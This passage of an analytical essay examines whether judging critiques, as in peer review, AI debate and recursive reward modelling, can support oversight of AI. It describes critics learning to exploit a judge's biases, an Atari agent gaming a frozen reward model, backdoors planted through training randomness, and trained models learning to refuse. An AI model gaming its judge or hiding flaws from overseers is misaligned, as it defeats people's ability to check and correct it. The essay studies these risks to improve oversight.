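2. When an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks it several times and decides by majority.
3. If enough confirmed analyses give the proof the same lowest score, the proof receives that score.
4. If no analysis reports a fault that survives the check, the proof receives a 1.

The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, it replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but give no figures.

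This procedure doesn't check analyses that report no faults, so if every analysis misses a fault, the flawed proof enters the training data as correct. Repetition helps if the misses are partly random. In its most thorough mode, the final system tries to find a proof that passes 64 separate checks. If each check had an independent 5% chance of detecting a certain fault, the chance that all 64 would miss it is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. But if the fault depends on a theorem that the model consistently gets wrong, all 64 checks may miss it.

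Shao and colleagues state that checking reported faults is easier than finding faults, and that models need fewer examples to learn to check. Recursive oversight depends on this claim, but they publish no comparison that tests it. Their system as a whole solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, with experts marking the proofs. These results don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

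### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason. Kong and colleagues collected 888 proofs written by AI models, and experts analysed each one from beginning to end. Other models then judged whether the proofs were valid and explained why. An OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the explanations by comparing them with the experts' analyses.

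| | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

GPT-5.5 gave wrong or incomplete reasons for about a quarter of its correct rejections. The models tested were leading models in mid-2026, and newer ones may do better.

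The results for gpt-oss-120b show how much judging a critique depends on having an answer key, which recursive oversight lacks. The model's grades for other models' explanations agreed with experts' grades 96.7% of the time when it had the experts' analysis to compare with, but it rejected only 38.7% of invalid proofs when it judged them without help.

Kong and colleagues also trained their verifier in two ways, rewarding either the verdict alone or both the verdict and the reasons. Rewarding reasons raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 67.3% to 72.1%, without making it reject more valid ones. Their grader had the experts' analysis during training, so it could penalise missed faults, unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier. But the test used only 94 proofs, so the gain amounts to fewer than five.

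Repeated checking helped more. Kong and colleagues had a later version of the verifier judge each proof eight times and accepted only proofs that passed every time. This raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%.

The system of AI agents for mathematical research described in *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) uses a similar rule. Several agents criticise a proof, and one concrete fatal flaw is enough to reject it, even if all the other agents approve. By contrast, area chairs at NeurIPS 2021 rarely passed on an issue that only one reviewer had raised. Giving one critic a veto is safe only if someone can recognise an invented flaw. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) therefore requires critics to provide evidence that a judge of limited ability can check, such as a counterexample or a failing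 test.

### Experts and models judging single criticisms

The first benchmarks of this kind in peer review treated experts' opinions as the right answer. In *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, Du and colleagues (2024) had experts mark deficient passages in reviews of language technology papers and asked models to find them. The leading models of the time did poorly.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, covering the natural sciences. In it, 45 scientists judged 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The journals' reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and three AI systems wrote the rest. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and, if so, how significant it was and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. This is close to the narrow task of deciding whether an objection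 is true.

Two experts judged 908 of the criticisms independently and agreed on whether they were correct 85.8% of the time. This sounds impressive, but experts considered most criticisms correct, so they would often have agreed by chance. The published figures imply that both experts called 743 criticisms correct and about 36 incorrect, and that they split on about 129. When one expert called a criticism incorrect, the other therefore agreed only about 36% of the time. (This calculation isn't in the study.)

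Experts' agreement on whether criticisms were correct had a Cohen's kappa of 0.28, compared with about 0.35 for the two NeurIPS committees' decisions in 2021. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which was 0.82, because kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the answers are the same. The experts seldom disagreed overall, but they agreed poorly on which criticisms were false, and an overseer needs to catch those. They agreed on significance, which had three levels, only 59.9% of the time (a kappa of 0.31).

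Kim and colleagues then gave the same task to AI models. They report that Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts on correctness 87.9% of the time, at or near the level of agreement between experts. However, going by the counts above, a judge who called every criticism correct would have agreed with an expert about 89% of the time, so the 87.9% doesn't show that the model can tell true criticisms from false ones.

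The study used GPT-5.4 as a filter, which is a better test. The model kept only the criticisms it judged correct, significant and well supported. The table shows the share it kept, calculated from the study's averages for 53 papers. "Good" criticisms are those the experts judged to meet all three standards.

| Source of the criticisms | Good criticisms that passed | Other criticisms that passed |
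|---|---|---|
| Three human reviewers | 58% | 36% |
| Three AI reviewers | 79% | 67% |

GPT-5.4 passed good criticisms more often than poor ones, but it was more likely to pass a poor criticism from an AI system than a good one from a human. The AI systems' criticisms were better on average, but this can explain only part of the gap between AI and human pass rates, because each column compares criticisms that experts had put in the same category.

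The format of the reviews probably matters. The AI reviewers had to state a claim and support it with quotations, while human reviewers wrote as they liked. One human reviewer complained that the main text did not refer to several figures. The AI judge rejected this because the text mentioned every figure, but both experts accepted it because the text never properly discussed the figures. An AI reviewer complained that a paper's code came with placeholder files instead of data. The AI judge found this detail convincing, but both experts rejected the complaint because the authors offered the data on request. The trial with padded reviews showed that people who rate reviews also favor text that looks thorough.

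The AI judge's assessment of some comments also affected its assessment of others. For one paper, some of a human reviewer's comments appeared to be about a different paper. The AI judge identified this and dismissed all of that reviewer's comments, including those about the right paper. Kim and colleagues suggest judging each criticism separately.

Models may favour their own criticisms in particular. In *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, Parsa and Rezaei (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol select the most useful criticisms from pools written by several models, without telling it which model wrote each one. Of the 320 it selected, 319 were its own. It may have recognised its own style, or its criticisms may have been better. No experts rated the criticisms, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

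Parsa and Rezaei also found that models are much better at producing relevant criticisms than at choosing between them. They generated 256 criticisms of each of ten ICLR papers, which together covered 79% of what human reviewers had raised, weighted by seriousness. The best 32 criticisms for each paper would have covered just as much. When models had to choose 32 without seeing the human reviews, their choices covered only 40% to 44%. Human reviewers can miss valid criticisms, but a gap this large suggests that models have trouble judging which criticisms matter.

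### AI reviews and area chairs' reasons

*What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) tests this judgment of importance against area chairs' reasons for their decisions. Jin took 48 AI safety papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, half of them accepted, and used language models to list the concerns in the official reviews and record how the area chair judged each one after the rebuttal. A concern counted as decisive if the area chair treated it as a reason to reject the paper, so accepted papers had none by definition. Jin then matched these concerns with those from four AI review systems.

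A single-prompt system running on Claude Opus found 68% of the decisive concerns about rejected papers, more than any other system. But it marked 52% of its own concerns about rejected papers as decisive and 49% of those about accepted papers, so it hardly distinguished papers with serious problems from papers without them. Depending on the system, AI reviewers marked between 10% and 55% of their concerns about accepted papers as decisive.

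Area chairs' decisions are an unreliable standard for counting false alarms. Given how often the NeurIPS committees disagreed, some of the concerns that Jin counts as false alarms might have been decisive for another area chair. Jin acknowledges this problem and reduced it by choosing papers with clear decisions and well-explained reasons.

Inconsistency among area chairs doesn't easily explain why the system was almost equally severe on accepted and rejected papers. Even with noisy decisions, rejected papers should have more serious flaws on average. The systems also read the final versions of accepted papers, in which authors had fixed some of the problems, but the original versions of rejected ones. One weakness in the evidence is that most of the systems don't label which of their concerns are decisive. For these systems, Jin had a language model infer this from the wording, so some of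 the severity may come from the model's interpretation.

The standard is also a weak test of correctness, since area chairs may repeat shared objections even when they are wrong. In Jin's comparison, an AI system would get no credit for finding a real error that everyone else had missed. On accepted papers, between 42% and 83% of the systems' concerns matched nothing in the official record, and an audit suggested that many of these unmatched concerns were legitimate.

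The experts in Kim and colleagues' study, who didn't rely on area chairs' decisions, also found that AI reviewers misjudged how serious problems were. Their most common complaint was that the systems did not know what was normal in a field. One AI reviewer criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out information needed to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the information was missing but considered the comment irrelevant, because physicists at CERN normally keep it internal. GPT-5.5 made a similar mistake in Kong and colleagues' test, where it rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a customary omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error.

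### The same model as reviewer and as area chair

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) compared how GPT-4o reviews papers with how it decides on them from other people's reviews. The comparison was part of a study of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML.

As a reviewer, GPT-4o gave nearly every ICLR paper a 6 or a 7 out of 10, including papers that human reviewers scored very low. But when Sharma and colleagues used it as an area chair and gave it the human reviews of 230 papers, it recommended accepting only 44. The conference had accepted 107, including all 44.

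GPT-4o therefore distinguished between papers much better when it had reviews to read. The reviews came with scores, however, and GPT-4o could have used these to pick out the best papers without understanding any of the arguments, so the result does not show that critiques are easier to judge than papers. A test with the scores removed would show whether it had judged the critiques themselves.

GPT-4o's recommendations matched the conference's decisions 72.6% of the time. The two NeurIPS committees agreed about as often in 2021, but the comparison favors GPT-4o because each committee had its own reviewers, while GPT-4o read the same reviews as the area chair whose decision it had to match. Huang's formula based on average scores probably matches about 86% of ICLR's decisions, though on a different set of papers. GPT-4o did worse because its threshold for acceptance was too high. A fair human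 benchmark would be a second area chair who read the same reviews, which Sharma and colleagues did not have.

Sharma and colleagues looked for words that language models use unusually often, and found signs that area chairs had made substantial use of AI in up to 49% of ICLR's 2025 meta-reviews. Papers with such meta-reviews had 24% higher odds of acceptance than others with similar scores. For a paper with a 50% chance of acceptance, that would mean an increase to about 55%.

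GPT-4o's decisions on its own were much harsher than those of human area chairs, so these area chairs were probably not copying its verdicts. They may have used AI mainly for acceptances, which are easier to write up, or lenient area chairs may be more likely to use it. The method can't distinguish area chairs who used AI to polish the wording from those who used it to weigh the arguments.

AI-assisted reviews were also more generous than other reviews, but only to weak papers. Sharma and colleagues think this explains most of their apparent preference for papers written with AI help, because those papers were more often weak.

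Agreeing with acceptance decisions on average is an easy test for a model to pass. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rate 300 ICLR papers, and all three rated accepted papers higher on average than rejected ones. A model could do this by recognising polished writing, without noticing any flaws in the papers.

Researchers can avoid relying on one area chair by checking what later happens to a paper. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) asked GPT-4o to judge papers from two finance conferences and tested whether its ratings predicted publication in a top journal within two years. Its ratings of correctness and clarity helped predict publication, but its ratings of originality and significance added no predictive power. Journal editors and referees are also inconsistent, but they made their decisions separately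 from the conferences. The result suggests that models judge soundness better than importance, although the study tested judgments of papers, not of critiques.

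## The argument from judging critiques to overseeing AI

One of the main proposals for overseeing AI through critiques cites peer review as a reason to expect success. The evidence from conferences supports a narrower conclusion, that judging critiques can remove many false objections but cannot find flaws the critics missed. Such judging may also stop working if critics learn what sways the judge.

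### Debate and recursive reward modelling

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the system that said the most true and useful things. Training then rewards the winner. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Each statement criticises the one before, until the debate reaches a claim the judge can settle.

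A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. Suppose one debater, Alice, says how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge can't count them, but can ask Alice how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. After about 30 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that perfect debaters could lead a judge with limited computing time to the right answer on any problem in a class called PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe this class is much larger than the set of problems whose solutions the judge could check alone.

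The method depends on Bob knowing which half is wrong. The proposal's central claim is that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say needs testing in each setting. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a known difficulty, the obfuscated argument, which is a long, complicated case for a wrong answer that the honest debater can't rebut concisely. Bob might know, for example, that the conclusion is false but not which step fails. The original theory also assumed that the honest debater could do an impractical amount of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed versions of debate that don't need this assumption.

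In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed building up oversight in stages. Developers train a reward model to predict a person's ratings of an AI system's output, then use its predictions to train the system. The trained system then helps the person rate a more capable system on a harder task, and so on. In one of their examples, one AI system writes research papers and another reviews them for correctness, clarity and novelty. They argue that research is often much easier to assess than to do, and point out that peer reviewers routinely assess it.

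Leike and colleagues also warn that if the person and the assisting systems neglect some aspect of the work, training may push that aspect in any direction, including a harmful one. They call it an important open question whether mistakes at one stage would cause larger ones at the next.

### Whether research is easier to judge than to produce

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) applies the same idea to research on making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI planned to have AI do more and more of this research while people focused on evaluating it, which the company believed to be substantially easier than doing the research.

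Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, defended this belief with the NeurIPS experiment. Authors typically spend more than 1,000 hours on a paper, while four reviewers spend perhaps 12 hours between them. Yet the two committees agreed on 77% of decisions, and on 94% of decisions about which papers to make orals or spotlights. Leike calls this agreement incredibly high, since people who rate AI output for OpenAI agree with each other 70–80% of the time.

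These percentages look much less impressive when compared with chance. Two lotteries with the committees' acceptance rates would have agreed on 65% of papers. For orals and spotlights, each committee chose about 3% of the papers, so lotteries would have agreed on 94.1%, compared with 94.6% for the committees. (This calculation isn't in Leike's post.) If OpenAI's raters choose between two answers, they would agree about half the time by chance, so 70–80% would be stronger agreement than the committees'.

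The committees beat chance on acceptance overall, with about 1% of the effort of writing the papers. This supports Leike's point that evaluation can take little effort. But this result compares judging papers with writing them, while recursive oversight also needs critiques to be easier to judge than papers. Leike gives a more relevant example in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large body of code, but if an AI system points one out, checking whether it is real is much easier.

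In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth traces a broad disagreement with Paul Christiano, a co-author of the debate proposal, to whether solutions are generally easy to verify. If they are, people can safely delegate work that they couldn't do themselves. Wentworth doubts that verification is generally easy, and thinks that even ordinary household goods often have flaws their owners never noticed. Defenders of delegation answer that someone who overlooks a flaw in a refrigerator would still find it much harder to build a better one. Both sides can be right, because checking can be easier than doing but still too unreliable for work where a missed flaw is dangerous.

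The same dispute arises over peer review. Sceptics say that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. Optimists reply that a security hole in a program may be hard to find but is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, and that AI systems can find these holes and point them out. This works for each hole they report, but a person who has confirmed and fixed all of those still doesn't know whether the program has others.

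*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that the answer depends on the kind of research. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a model's score on a test, and is easy to evaluate. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, in which experiments and mathematics expose mistakes. Conceptual research, as in philosophy, is harder to evaluate because people can check it only by thinking about it, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement that way. Carlsmith suggests automating the more testable research first and using it to improve methods for evaluating the rest. Anthropic has since reported success in automating the measurable kind. Its AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, and their best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers.

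Carlsmith also doubts that assistance can always make people able to judge work they couldn't evaluate alone. A large team of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, even if AI systems divided it into small tasks and debated the difficult points. People also rely on knowing that their colleagues are trying to do good work. A manager may catch an employee's honest mistakes but miss a bug the employee hid on purpose.

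Oversight can fail without deliberate sabotage. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment research includes many tasks with no clear criteria, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. AI systems could then make errors that nobody detects and produce a compelling but badly mistaken assessment that a dangerous system is safe.

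### Four premises

An argument for recursive oversight needs at least four premises:

1. A critique is easier to judge than the work it criticises.
2. The judge does not share the critic's blind spots.
3. The advantage survives at each further level of critique.
4. Critics do not learn to exploit the judge's biases.

### Whether the critique is easier to judge

Evidence from conferences gives little support for this premise when people judge whether a review is good, since people who rate reviews agree with each other about as much as people who rate papers. The support is only slightly stronger when people judge whether an objection is true. The experts in Kim and colleagues' study of journal reviews often disagreed about which criticisms were false. Wen and colleagues' exam experiment supports the premise more strongly, but each of its questions had a single right answer.

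Recent debate experiments help explain when critiques are useful. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong AI model solve programming or logic problems and argue for its solutions. In the debate condition, the same model also acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model, which could see the problem and solution throughout, judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no measurable difference for the other two.

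The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its criticisms. In the two pairs where it didn't help, the critic was about as good as the judge. The judge also checked much less after seeing the critique and took the criticism on trust. Some ICLR area chairs do something similar when they decide from the reviews without reading the paper. In the three pairs where the critic helped, judges improved mainly by accepting wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Elasky and colleagues present their explanation of when critics help as a hypothesis because they have only five pairs.

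*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known technologies, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each copy made three statements of up to 100 words. By design, about half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI system that argued for one answer didn't improve accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

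The gain is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the judges chose between two statements, so coin tosses would have been right half the time. The percentages suggest there were 92 judges, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68% for their final accuracy. This rough calculation isn't in the study. Debate weakened false beliefs, but it may not have enabled people to tell which side was right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, where debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9% and a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

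Debate's effect on accuracy was less consistent with AI judges. When Carro and colleagues gave the models no false beliefs to start with, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

### Caught flaws and false alarms

An example with invented numbers shows what judging critiques can achieve even if the premise about difficulty holds. Suppose 20 of 100 pieces of work are flawed. A critic finds the flaw in 60% of the flawed works and raises a false objection to 20% of the sound ones. A judge then reads only the objections and upholds 85% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. The last column adds a second, equally good critic whose mistakes are independent of the first's, and the judge rules on each objection separately.

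| | One critic, no judge | One critic and a judge | Two critics and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed works caught, out of 20 | 12 | 10.2 | 15.2 |
| False alarms, out of 80 sound works | 16 | 4.8 | 9.3 |
| Share of rejected works that are flawed | 43% | 68% | 62% |
| Share of accepted works that are flawed | 11.1% | 11.5% | 6.4% |

The judge removes more than two-thirds of the false alarms but also dismisses about two real flaws. This is a good trade if false alarms do serious harm, as they do to authors whose sound papers a conference rejects. But the accepted works are slightly worse than before. The critic missed eight flaws, and a judge who reads only objections can't find them. Even a perfect judge would therefore catch only 12 flawed works, and critiques of the critic's objections wouldn't raise that limit.

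To catch more flaws, the judge has to examine the work or hear from more critics. If the judge also read the works that drew no objection, as some NeurIPS area chairs did in 2025, and found a quarter of the missed flaws, that would catch two more, probably with some new false alarms. Adding a second critic catches five more. Judging makes a second critic practical, because without a judge, two critics would raise false alarms about 29 of the 80 sound works.

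### Shared blind spots

The second critic helps this much in this example only because its mistakes are independent of the first critic's. If both critics miss the same eight flaws, the total can't rise above 12. A judge that shares a critic's misunderstanding may also uphold a false objection based on it.

Reviewers come from different laboratories and disagree a great deal, but sometimes they all miss the same error. This probably happens more often with AI systems, as Mueller's comparison of scoring errors suggests, because developers train them on similar data.

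A jury of AI judges may not solve the problem. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examines what a model learns when AI judges supply its reward. If the judges share a doubt, the trained model learns to refuse, and combining several judges into a jury doesn't prevent this. The paper also cites evidence that AI models struggle to judge whether an answer is correct when they can't answer the question themselves and have no reference answer.

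Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven judges. For people, a weighted vote worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. For AI judges, no method of combining opinions significantly improved the group's accuracy, even as the number of judges grew. In discussions among similar judges, those who were outnumbered were more likely to give up a correct answer than to fix a wrong one, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed. Conference reviewers' scores also converge during discussion, without clear signs that they become more accurate.

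A person at the end of the chain probably shares fewer blind spots with an AI critic than another AI system does. But a person who understands less than the critic has to take more of its critique on trust.

### Further levels of critique

Conferences have several levels of judgment, but there is little evidence that each one improves on the last. The NeurIPS committees' decisions in 2021 were about as repeatable as a cut-off on the first reviewers' scores would have been. No conference appears to have measured how often senior area chairs, who are another level, correct an area chair's mistakes. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the changes in accuracy at the third level were small enough to be due to chance.

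Elasky and colleagues found that judges did just as well without the rebuttal rounds, when they saw only the critic's opening statement. Perhaps one critique was enough for these problems, since the judge could test its claims against the program or puzzle. Debate is supposed to help most when both the work and the first critique are too hard to judge, and this experiment didn't test that case.

Extra levels also add opportunities for error. Suppose an oversight system passes a verdict through three judgments, each with an independent 10% chance of reversing it. The final verdict is right if none of the judgments goes wrong or if exactly two do and cancel out, which has a probability of

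0.9³ + 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² ≈ 76%.

A person who could judge the work directly with 70% accuracy would do better using this chain, but one with 80% accuracy would do worse. The chain therefore helps only if the person's final question is enough easier than the original one to make up for the errors made along the way. Elasky and colleagues cite a study by Engels and colleagues in which every oversight method tested, including debate, succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

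### Training critics against a biased judge

Padding a review with empty text raises its ratings, but few reviewers have much reason to do this. They write only a few reviews a year, and the most they can gain is a free registration or some recognition. An AI critic in training may write many thousands of critiques and receive a reward for each. Training reinforces whatever the judge likes, so the critic can learn to exploit the judge's biases without intending to deceive.

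This can happen abruptly, as in the invented example. Suppose the critic gains a point for each objection the judge upholds and loses a point for each one the judge rejects. A true objection gains 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 points on average, and a false one loses 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the critic does best by reporting only real flaws. Then suppose the critic discovers a style that persuades the judge to uphold 60% of false objections. Each false objection now gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. The critic therefore benefits from objecting to all 80 sound works, and the judge wrongly rejects 48 of them, compared with about five before.

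Leike and colleagues describe a real case from Atari games. Researchers trained a model to predict how well people would think an agent was playing, then stopped updating that model and used it to train a new agent. The agent's predicted performance kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues recommend collecting human feedback throughout training so that people can correct such exploits as they appear. They still think this kind of exploit may be the greatest weakness of their approach.

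Exploits of style may be the most dangerous. According to *Blind Spots Travel*, an exploit spreads beyond the training examples if it is tied to a form of answer, but not if it is tied to one particular answer. Length, for example, can be exploited on almost any subject. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) warns that researchers who automatically optimise the instructions for AI systems largely assume that the judge's scores are trustworthy. A bias that adds some error to a one-off evaluation can determine the result when a system optimises for the judge's scores.

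Debate gives each side a reason to expose the other's tricks, and training with it has so far had mixed but encouraging results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates* reports that judges became more accurate when models were trained to win debates against copies of themselves. Carro and colleagues cite two newer studies. In Wells and colleagues (2026), debaters trained with a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. In Kenton and colleagues (2026), debate training led to less cheating for reward than a standard method based on AI feedback. So training against an imperfect judge can do more good than harm, at least with current debaters and judges.

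Developers need independent answers to know when this stops being true, because the judge's verdicts will become more favorable as the critic learns to write critiques the judge rates highly. DeepSeek's proof verifier illustrates the difficulty, since the model that graded the improved verifier had also supplied its reward during training.

### How AI oversight differs from a conference

In some ways, AI oversight should be easier than peer review. Area chairs are volunteers with many papers and tight deadlines. Many of the disagreements they judge concern novelty or importance, where there may be no right answer. An AI developer can pay judges to spend a day on one objection, and can restrict them to questions of fact.

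Developers can also demand more from AI critics than conferences can from reviewers. They can reject any objection without evidence the judge can check, and ask for a simpler explanation as often as the judge likes. They can plant known flaws in the work to measure how many the critics miss and which false objections the judges believe. Doing this routinely at a conference would waste a lot of reviewers' scarce time.

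Other differences make AI oversight harder. Most reviewers want to give an honest opinion, while an advanced AI system might try to mislead its judge. Leike points out that someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden backdoor in a model. An evaluator who doesn't know about this technique would miss the backdoor when reading the training code. Running suspicious code to see what it does may also be too dangerous. Leike suggests that without that test, rewriting the code could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

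The human judge is also in a weaker position than an area chair. Area chairs are researchers in the same field as the authors, and when they distrust the reviews, they can read the paper. A person overseeing work that no human can follow would have only the critiques.
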